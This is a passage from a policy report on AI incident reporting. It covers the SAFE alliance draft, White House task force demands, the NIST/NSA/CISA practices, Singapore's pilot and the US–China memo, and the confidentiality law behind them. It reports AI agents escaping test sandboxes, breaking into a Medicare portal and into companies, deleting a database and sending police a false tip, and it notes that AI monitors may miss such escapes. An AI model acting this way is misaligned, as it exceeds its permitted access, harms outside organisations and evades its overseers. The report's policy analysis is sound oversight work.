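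Under the default, the payroll company's report would stay private, but the lesson that outdated address lists can send an agent into someone else's server would be published. This would help other companies nearly as much as a public report under the company's name, and the company would have much less reason to withhold details from the confidential report. The default would be harder to apply to a famous case such as the Hugging Face breach, because readers would have guessed which companies any useful lesson concerned.

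The proposal also leaves open who should hold the reports. Accascina wants public bodies such as the OECD to help design SAFE's categories and tests and to distribute its lessons, but he does not ask for them to have a veto or access to confidential reports. The alliance would therefore continue to hold them, and a company that distrusted it could not report to a public institution instead.

### What has happened since August

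On 2 September the Linux Foundation took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance from NVIDIA. NVIDIA sells chips to many of the companies that might report, so the move partly addresses the worry about commercial control. But the Linux Foundation is a membership organisation for companies, not a public body like NASA. At the time of the move, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments, and anyone could suggest changes to the draft on GitHub.

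Some alliance members develop their own models. The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation* lists Microsoft and Mistral as members, and Amazon has contributed software. Through Mistral, SAFE could reach at least one developer that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange leaves out. Joining the alliance does not commit members to report through SAFE, which was still a draft when they joined.

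OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance when the Linux Foundation took over, and SiliconANGLE had reported in August that Google had not joined either. SAFE could operate without them, because thousands of other organisations run agents, many of them on these companies' models. A bank could report what an agent based on Claude had done in the bank's systems, but it could not explain how Anthropic had trained the model. Nobody would have to tell SAFE about an escape during one of Anthropic's own tests.

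## Reporting to the US government

In October 2026 the US government began asking AI companies to tell it promptly when their models cause incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, assigned a defence official to design a reporting process for AI developers. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that include notifying the government. By early December there was no public sign that the task force's process had opened.

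### NIST's workshop and report

Earlier federal work on cyberattacks included an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

NIST had already held a workshop on the wider question of managing AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published the findings as Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

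In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists a broad range of AI incidents in slides on NIST's website. They include unintentional incidents, such as discrimination and user error, and deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data. The White House has since focused on breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

NIST plans to explore new resources for model developers and to clarify who is responsible for what when different companies develop, deploy and use a model. Its list of future work also includes "incident information sharing". NIST had already joined the NSA and CISA in advising companies to notify the government before it had finished working out how the information should be shared.

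### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Some later accounts list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six companies.

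The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
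3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

All reports in this scheme go to the company's own board. Mascellino describes no duty to tell the government or an organisation harmed by a model. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

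The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days after the signing, the White House was demanding that AI companies disclose incidents immediately.

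### Three late disclosures

The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had filed visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. Other developers had also been slow to disclose incidents.

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. News organisations were reporting the breach by 23 September. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

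In July, an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false homicide tip. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

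| Case | Known dates | Main known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Australia told a month after OpenAI discovered the breach; public by 23 September | Between discovery and telling the victim |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Tip sent in July; detected in late September; police told in early October; public on 9 October | Before the company noticed |
| Three companies (Google) | Intrusions during the summer; public in September, after nearly two months | Before telling the public |

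A duty to report promptly would have helped most in the Medicare case, because OpenAI knew about the breach for a month and could have warned Australia. It would have made much less difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic told the police within a couple of weeks of finding the tip, and most of the delay came before that. In the Gemini case, a confidential report to the US government would not have informed the public unless officials had published something.

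Finding incidents is as important as reporting them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is so much data to check. If these monitors miss an escape, the company won't know to report it unless a victim complains.

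Preparation can also shorten the time between discovering an incident and filing a useful report. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to prepare by listing an AI system's accounts and keys, mapping the data it handles and documenting how it fails. A company that has done this can work out more quickly which outside organisations an agent may have reached.

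### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Its four leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

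The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Michael took charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a separate working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

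Michael's process would have to handle different kinds of information. A developer whose model weights are stolen may want help from the intelligence agencies. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may need a warning within hours. A jailbreak is a flaw that an outside researcher may discover before anyone has used it to cause harm. A process open only to developers would miss the researcher's report unless the developer passed it on.

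Little existing law supports the task force's demand. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. State laws require some reports, but no breakout so far has clearly met their definition of a critical safety incident.

However, the government can put pressure on a developer in other ways. In June it sent Anthropic an export control letter after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the model became unavailable. That episode could discourage developers from reporting jailbreaks of their own models to the White House.

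### The October practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The last three concern reporting:

- Practice 8, "Coordinate with Affected Parties"
- Practice 9, "Notify Government"
- Practice 10, "Share Information Publicly"

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. Some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. The agencies advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores in advance and to rehearse how it would report an incident.

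Another recommendation is that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The victim may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. Victims can't easily tell which developer's agent is responsible, but if they suspect one, they need to reach someone there who can check the logs and stop the agent.

Hoefer writes that companies can use the guidance's channels to report near misses as well as incidents to all three agencies. A developer could therefore report an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment, even though the state laws would generally not require it to.

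According to Hoefer, the guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and prepare a report afterwards. A company that did all this could give the government a much fuller account than the OECD's form would. In the PocketOS case, where an agent deleted the company's database, such records should show how the agent found the key and which commands it sent. Most of this work takes time, though, so an immediate notice could contain only the first findings.

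In its own announcement on 20 October, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices. It expects organisations that adopt them to be better prepared to report "any incidents" that occur while they evaluate models. But the announcement describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", whereas the practices also count actions that affect nobody outside the company. A company that read only the announcement might not report an agent that escaped from its test environment and did nothing else.

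In its announcement, the NSA doesn't promise to keep a reporter's identity secret or to protect companies from penalties. It also doesn't explain whether the agencies would pass reports to one another or to the task force. CISA, one of the three agencies, was not part of the task force in early November, so a developer that contacted CISA promptly might still hear from the White House that it had failed to notify the government.

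Victims cannot rely on the practices either, because they are voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Under Practice 8, OpenAI would have coordinated with the Australian government, but a company that ignored the practice would not break any rule.

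### Does the warning discourage candour?

The table compares the two parts of the US government's approach with the principles behind aviation's reporting system.

| Principle | ASRS | Super Intelligence Force | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary participation | Yes | The White House demands reports, but no federal law clearly requires them | Yes |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and other identifying details | No public promise | None promised in the NSA's announcement |
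| Independence | NASA cannot punish pilots | Intelligence and defence officials lead the work | Three government agencies receive reports |
| No punishment | No fine or suspension for many mistakes reported within ten days | Leaders warn that delay "will not be tolerated" | No protection mentioned in the NSA's announcement |

The task force's approach is therefore closer to mandatory notification than to confidential reporting. It might still work, but there are several reasons to think it will make companies less candid.

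The warning could penalise companies for searching their old logs for incidents. Anthropic found the false tip about two months after its model sent it. If officials treat such a discovery as late notification, a company that searches takes a risk that a less careful competitor avoids. Officials could reduce this problem by counting the delay from discovery, but then a company with poor monitoring would not be considered late in reporting incidents it never found.

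Asking companies to "take responsibility" may also conflict with their lawyers' advice. Duball describes a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges that the company violated a computer fraud law and that its agents' autonomy is no excuse. Anthropic has warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing such claims would hesitate to tell the government in writing that an incident was its fault, especially before it knew the cause.

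The criminal risk is smaller. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. Prosecution for the intrusion is therefore unlikely, but a company could still face civil lawsuits or pressure from the White House.

Finally, a reporting process for developers gives their employees little protection. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. If the company decides what goes into its report, managers who dismissed a warning can leave it out. To prevent this, Michael's process would need a separate route for employees.

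Supporters of pressure can point to how companies acted without it. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia, and Google told the public only after a journalist called. Even without a promise of confidentiality, both companies could have known that an organisation might want to be told that their model had entered its systems. OpenAI said it delayed notice in the Medicare case because it wanted to finish its investigation, and did not cite fear of punishment. A clear demand for early notice directly addresses that reason for delay.

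Large AI developers can also usually survive an embarrassing report, whereas a pilot who admits a mistake may lose a licence and a livelihood. Developers have lawyers and security staff, and they want the government's goodwill. The threat of losing it may persuade them to report incidents they would otherwise have investigated privately for weeks. Experience with medical devices also suggests that pressure can get companies to report, since most device reports come from manufacturers that are required to file them.

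Intelligence and defence officials may also be the right people to receive some reports. If a foreign government steals a model's weights or uses a jailbreak to prepare an attack, these officials can compare the report with classified information and respond. NASA's independence would help little in such a case.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosures fits both views. The company told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, the day before the White House publicly demanded immediate disclosure, so the demand cannot have caused the report. But Anthropic had signed the accord the previous week, and OpenAI had just faced criticism over Australia. Anthropic may have reported because it thought it was right, because it expected someone to find out, or both.

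The warning also leaves room for some leniency. Taken literally, it applies to companies that report late, fail to correct the problem or avoid responsibility, not to every company whose model misbehaves. Aviation also has a reporting deadline, but pilots know how they will be treated if they report on time. The task force has made no comparable public promise to companies that report promptly.

Pressure to report probably works best when an outsider may reveal the incident anyway. The Australian government or the Philadelphia police could complain publicly, so the company takes a risk by staying silent. But outsiders are unlikely to learn about an agent that tried to escape and failed. The company risks little by keeping that near miss private, while reporting it could bring unwelcome questions from the White House. The warning may therefore get companies to report intrusions faster without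 getting them to report many near misses.

The government could require immediate notice when an agent enters another organisation's systems, but let NIST receive reports of near misses without telling the task force which company submitted them. The October practices already include a channel to NIST, but companies would need a credible promise about what happens to the reports.

### Where the process stood in early December

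On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord, and the White House published deadlines for their commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
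| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines is for reporting incidents to the government. The first could still help, because a team that watches models closely might find something like the false homicide tip in days instead of months. An external auditor might also learn about near misses that nobody else outside the company has seen. But the commitments are voluntary, the accord has auditors report to the company's board, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

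Michael attended the meeting, but there was still no public sign of a reporting form, a list of events to report or a rule about who could read the reports. The task force had until February to settle these questions. In the meantime, a developer whose agent broke into another company could notify NIST, the NSA and CISA under the voluntary practices, and would have to notify California if the incident met the state's narrow definition. The White House also expected to be told immediately, but had not publicly defined "immediately".

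## Proposals to share reports between countries

An AI model built in one country can cause an incident in another, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries exchange reports of AI failures and near misses. A separate, unsigned proposal would have the United States and China notify each other of serious incidents within 48 hours. By early December there was no public sign that any government had started either scheme.

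### Singapore's pilot

On 21 September 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Singapore and Australia, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. Among other things, they asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

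After the Australian breach, Singapore and other countries also directly asked major AI companies for full and immediate transparency, according to *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026). K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" (*Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*, CNA, 2026). But governments would still depend on what the companies noticed and chose to tell them.

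Wong's pilot would also collect information from organisations that use AI. He proposed it on 28 October at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for the European Commission and 22 countries. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him saying that users "encounter serious failures or near misses that reveal significant risks". Existing rules may not require anyone to report these events, but Wong argued that other countries could learn from them, as airlines learn from near misses.

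Participation would be voluntary, and Wong suggested starting small:

1. Interested countries agree on categories of incident and on what information to share.
2. They explore how to collect and exchange that information securely.
3. They test the arrangement, identify practical difficulties and then consider whether to set up a wider one.

He also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the work and build on existing efforts. The OECD's 29 criteria could therefore serve as a first draft of the shared categories. Governments would choose the categories, giving public institutions more influence than Accascina sought for them in SAFE. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that the exchange would have to respect "legitimate security and commercial sensitivities".

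Suppose the hospital group whose agent tried to delete the appointments database is in Singapore, and the agent's supplier also sells to hospitals in Finland. The failed command harmed nobody, so the group has no duty to report it. Under the pilot, the group could still report the event to a Singaporean agency, which would record it in an agreed category and inform its Finnish counterpart. Finnish hospitals could then check what their own agents can delete.

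This would work only if the supplier, whose engineer found the failed command, had told the hospital group about it. Users can more easily report failures that disrupt their work, though they often can't explain the cause.

Wong left the participants to work out how to exchange reports securely. They would have to decide who in each country holds the reports, whether a business can report without giving its name to foreign governments, and whether a recipient can pass a report to its regulators.

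Finland and Norway responded cautiously, saying in a joint statement after the meeting that experts from interested countries would consider ways to improve AI safety and security. EconoTimes reported that they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

### The Paris Declaration and other later steps

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. They agreed on the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In its third commitment, the signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also mention "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include some near misses.

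The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential, but it does not set up a pilot. It commits the signatories only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. The declaration also does not define "AI control incidents", a term that resembles the one US agencies had adopted a month earlier. Before exchanging reports, governments would have to decide whether, for example, an agent tricked by an attacker counts as such an incident.

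Governments made a firmer promise to individuals, committing to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer could use such a channel in her own country, but the declaration doesn't specify whether her report could be shared with other countries.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as initial signatories, including Finland and Norway. The Dutch version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Singapore is on neither list, though the declaration was still open to new signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury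 secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for lacking force.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures matter because their models caused several of the known incidents. These companies could warn a foreign government directly, even if their own government did not take part in any exchange. But the declaration sets no deadline and names no contact point, and OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal went to a general public inbox.

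Norway has since agreed to work more closely with Britain on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, the two countries plan for Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart to exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The statement is not legally binding and does not set up a channel for incident reports. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic-Baltic group could try part of Wong's idea, but it has announced no plan to do so.

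These agreements give no international body a formal role in exchanging reports. The Paris Declaration mentions the network of national AI safety and security institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but only as a way to make evaluations easier to compare. In the September call, signatories asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability, but they did not ask for it to collect incident reports.

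### A channel between the United States and China

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a short, undated policy memo with no named author. It was probably written in the first half of 2025, because it refers to CNAISDA, a Chinese AI safety association launched that February, and to the US AI Safety Institute, which the American government renamed in June. Neither government is known to have responded to it.

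The memo's main aim is to prevent escalation. It warns that one country could mistake a small AI failure for a deliberate attack because the two distrust each other and talk too little. For example, an American company's agent could escape from a test, break into a Chinese electricity company and cut off power for two hours. Chinese officials could trace the intrusion to American computers, but they could not tell that nobody had ordered it.

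Under the proposal, a government would report an incident if an AI system caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

The American government would have 48 hours from the incident to notify China through an existing secure point of contact. It would send a short summary that includes a model card and describes the nature of the failure, its effects, whether the company had contained it, and any follow-up measures. A working group of developers from both countries would review the report. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. National institutions would coordinate the work, and the memo suggests an international institute could eventually take over.

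In the example, Chinese officials would learn from the summary which model was involved and that the company had stopped the agent. The electricity company could confirm that the intrusion had ended. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same summary, so the officials would need a reason to believe it. Technical logs might help, though the memo does not propose including any. Help with repairs might also persuade them, since an attacker would have little reason to undo the damage.

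The thresholds do not fit the memo's purpose very well. If an AI trading program lost a New York bank $250,000, the loss would qualify for reporting, though China would have no urgent need to know about it. An intrusion by an agent into a Chinese ministry's email system might not qualify if it did no damage, even though officials could easily mistake it for espionage. To prevent such misunderstandings, the channel would need to cover unauthorised intrusions into the other country's systems, even harmless ones, and could leave out most domestic losses.

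The deadline is also unrealistic for incidents that nobody notices at first, such as Anthropic's visa applications. The US government could not reliably warn China without prompt reports from American companies, which no federal law clearly requires. The European Commission has more power to demand information, but disputes over the AI Act's reporting duties could delay its warnings too.

| | Singapore's pilot | US–China memo | Paris Declaration |
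|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Learning from users' experience | Preventing escalation | Early warning and a coordinated response |
| Who would share reports | Interested countries | The two governments | Governments and companies |
| Events | Serious failures and near misses | Incidents above set levels of harm | Serious cyber and control incidents, and warning signs of serious harm |
| Deadline | None proposed | 48 hours | None; information should be "timely" |
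| Who would review reports | Not settled | Developers from both countries | Not settled |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposed; expert talks promised | Proposed; no known government response | Signed, but the signatories have only agreed to explore a mechanism |

### Why governments might hold back

An incident report can reveal what a country's AI systems can do. If an unreleased American model broke into a well-defended network, China would learn something from even a brief account about the model's hacking skills and the weaknesses in its developer's security. The memo's short summary limits this problem, because the American government could report that the company had stopped the model without explaining how it got in. Sharing a model card for an unreleased model could also give a rival valuable information, though the cards for released models are often public already.

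The joint working group makes the problem harder. Developers have the expertise to judge what went wrong, but they compete with one another and would probably want more detail than the summary contains. The American company might refuse to show its logs to a Chinese competitor, and the Chinese developers could reasonably say they can't assess the incident without them. The memo does not explain how the group would settle such a dispute. Government specialists might be more acceptable as reviewers of commercial secrets, but less acceptable when the incident involves military systems.

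A report could also expose a company to action by foreign regulators. The European Commission took part in the meeting where Wong proposed his pilot, and it has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' intrusions. If a bank in Singapore reported that an agent running on an OpenAI model had made unauthorised payments, and Singapore shared the report with the Commission, European officials might use it in a case against OpenAI. OpenAI would have had no say in the report and perhaps no chance to correct it.

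Singapore could remove OpenAI's name, but then other countries would not know which model to check. Wong's promise to respect commercial sensitivities does not settle whether to name the company. The US–China memo is clearer in principle, since it calls for non-punitive reporting, but it doesn't specify whose penalties it would rule out. A promise between two governments might stop them from retaliating against each other but still let a regulator fine a company. To prevent such fines, the governments would have to write that protection into their agreement and bind their own regulators to it.

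Governments may also keep quiet for strategic reasons. A country might want to hide a failure in a military system, or a flaw in a rival's model that its own intelligence agencies could use. It might also fear that reporting ten incidents would make it look more careless than a country that reported none. In a voluntary scheme, the other participants could not tell whether a country that reported nothing had had no incidents.

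The proposals try to make reporting less burdensome. The memo offers confidentiality and limits reports to serious harm. Wong would start with willing countries and test the exchange before expanding it. Tan Kiat How, another Singaporean minister, argued at a forum on Singapore's ties with China that countries can agree on incident reporting without regulating AI in the same way. He wanted channels "that remain open, even when competition is intense" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

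A narrow scope may help rival countries start sharing reports, but it excludes most of the near misses they could learn from. Countries that trust each other could share these more freely, which is a reason to prefer Wong's small groups to a single worldwide scheme. Wong also relies on reports from users, which makes it less effective for a country to withhold reports about widely used models for strategic reasons. If the United States withheld a report about an American model, a hospital in Singapore or a bank in Norway might still report the same failure. Foreign users could not report failures in a model used only inside its developer's laboratory or an army.

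## How far reports can be kept confidential

A reporting system can make three separate promises to a person or company that reports an incident:

- It will hide who reported and which company the report concerns.
- It will hide what the report contains.
- It will stop others from using the report against whoever filed it.

Proposals for AI often use "confidentiality" for all of these protections, but a system can offer one without the others. NASA publishes much of what pilots tell it but hides who they are. An agency could instead keep a report from the public while giving a prosecutor both the report and the company's name. Robusto calls for a law to guarantee confidentiality, but if the law only kept reports from the public, it would do little for a company that mainly fears a regulator.

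| System | Hides who reported | Hides the content | Bars use against the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Yes | No, NASA publishes de-identified reports | By the FAA, except for crimes and accidents |
| Proposed hub at NIST | Yes, from everyone but its staff | Partly, only government sees sensitive technical details | No clear rule |
| Moran's bill | No, developers report to the Commerce Department by name | Exempt from public-records laws | Yes, but not evidence obtained independently |
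| MITRE's exchange | Yes, from other members | Partly, members see an anonymised version | None announced |
| CISA's playbook | Not through its traffic light labels | Yes, the labels limit who may receive it | Not through the labels |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Terms not public | Yes, from non-members | Members may use it only for safety and security |
| SAFE draft | Intended | Partly, members also publish their own accounts | No |
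| October practices and White House task force | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Among the AI incident-reporting designs, only Moran's bill clearly limits what the government may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restrains competitors, but a private contract cannot stop a court or regulator from demanding the information.

### One report from six developers

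Suppose six companies develop frontier models, and one of them reports to a custodian that its coding agent escaped in March while Larch, an outside laboratory, was evaluating it. The agent got out through a flaw in Larch's file-transfer software. The custodian removes the company's name, but people in the industry know roughly who was testing what, because companies announce their products and often name their evaluators.

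| Developer | Product under test | Month | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coding agent | March | Larch |
| B | Coding agent | March | Alder |
| C | Coding agent | March | Own staff |
| D | Coding agent | June | Larch |
| E | Voice assistant | March | Larch |
| F | Voice assistant | June | Alder |

A reader can rule out E and F from the words "coding agent", D from the month, and B and C from Larch's name, so the report must be about A. The custodian can protect A by removing more details, but each detail is useful to somebody.

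| Detail removed | Remaining candidates | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A, B, C | D and E do not learn that their evaluator's software has a flaw |
| Month | A, D | Nobody can tell whether Larch has updated the software since |
| Product | A, E | Nobody can tell whether the escape required an agent that writes code |
| All three | All six | Almost everything except that an agent escaped from a test |

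A's competitors can narrow the list further because each knows about its own incidents. If the custodian removes only the month, D can rule itself out and conclude that the report came from A. E can do the same if the custodian removes only the product. A list of two companies may be enough to keep a journalist from identifying A, but it doesn't hide A from the other company on the list.

Readers can also combine separate publications to recover details the custodian withheld. Suppose a warning mentions a coding agent at Larch but omits the month, and the custodian's annual statistics later show that its only report involving Larch came from March. A reader who sees both can identify A.

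In this case, the custodian could do better than deleting details by asking Larch to warn its clients about the flaw in its software without mentioning any incident. D and E would then get the information they most need. This would not work if the cause were how A trained its model, because the useful lesson would then be about A. Outside evaluators will probably appear in many reports, since NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to work with them.

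NASA can hide a reporter's identity much more easily, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots. A bulletin about an airline captain who misheard an instruction while approaching Denver in March could describe any of hundreds of people. NASA still has to remove the flight number and exact date, which would narrow it down to a crew of two, but other pilots can learn the lesson without those details.

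Companies that use AI are also easier to keep anonymous than those that develop it. Thousands of firms run coding agents, so a report like the one about PocketOS's deleted database could protect the firm by omitting its name, but naming the model would still identify its developer.

Confidentiality gives employees less protection from their own employers. In the hospital example, the engineer found the failed command in the logs, and few of her colleagues would have known about it. Her managers would probably recognise the story even in a report that named neither her nor the company.

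### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The main American law protecting companies that share security information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015" but separate from the agency CISA. The agency's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) explains that the law covers sharing among companies and with federal, state and local government.

In early December 2026, the Act was in force only under a temporary extension. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods in spending bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The latest extension ran until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend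 the Act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

The law has lapsed several times in two years, so a company cannot be sure that it will still apply when an incident happens. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Many AI companies would be sharing for the first time.

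The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definitions in the U.S. Code (2024) do not require a human attacker. They describe a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data, for instance by exposing, altering or blocking access to the data. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused.

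The Act therefore probably reaches some AI incidents without an attacker:

- **The Hugging Face breach.** OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and their escape from the sandbox was a method of defeating a security control.
- **PocketOS.** The deletion damaged the availability of data, and a key with excessive powers looks like a security vulnerability. A lawyer might still argue about whether the agent's action was an "unauthorized effort", since it used a working key.
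- **The visa applications.** The Act probably does not cover these, because the model sent forms through a public website and compromised no system.
- **Discriminatory tenant screening.** This has nothing to do with computer security, so the Act does not apply.

Even when an agent breaks into a system, the Act covers only part of what a good incident report would contain. It covers the agent's route out of the sandbox as an indicator. It probably doesn't cover an engineer's view that managers rushed the test, or that training had rewarded the model for ignoring obstacles, because nobody needs that view to identify the threat. Yet such explanations could help other developers most in avoiding the same mistake.

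Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the current definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he wants Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks. The Act's definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. This could leave out some attempts to copy a model, even though Frontier Model Forum members reportedly warn each other about such attempts.

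### How a report can get out

**Court discovery.** In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and often from outsiders such as a custodian. The 2015 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, blocks lawsuits over sharing an indicator, but not lawsuits over the incident itself. Its rules on information given to the government do not keep that information out of discovery, but they preserve existing legal privileges, so a company does not lose trade secret protection by sharing its secrets with the government.

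A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA goes further by barring anyone from using a report made under it as evidence or obtaining the report through discovery. The same applies to drafts and other records that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Logs, emails and anything else the company would have produced anyway remain open to discovery.

The words "sole purpose" leave a large gap. Companies following the October practices would analyse the root cause of a control incident and write a report afterwards. Engineers would use that analysis to repair the system, so its sole purpose would not be reporting, and a plaintiff could probably demand it. A company could write a separate analysis for CISA, but its lawyers might then urge the engineers to put less in their own.

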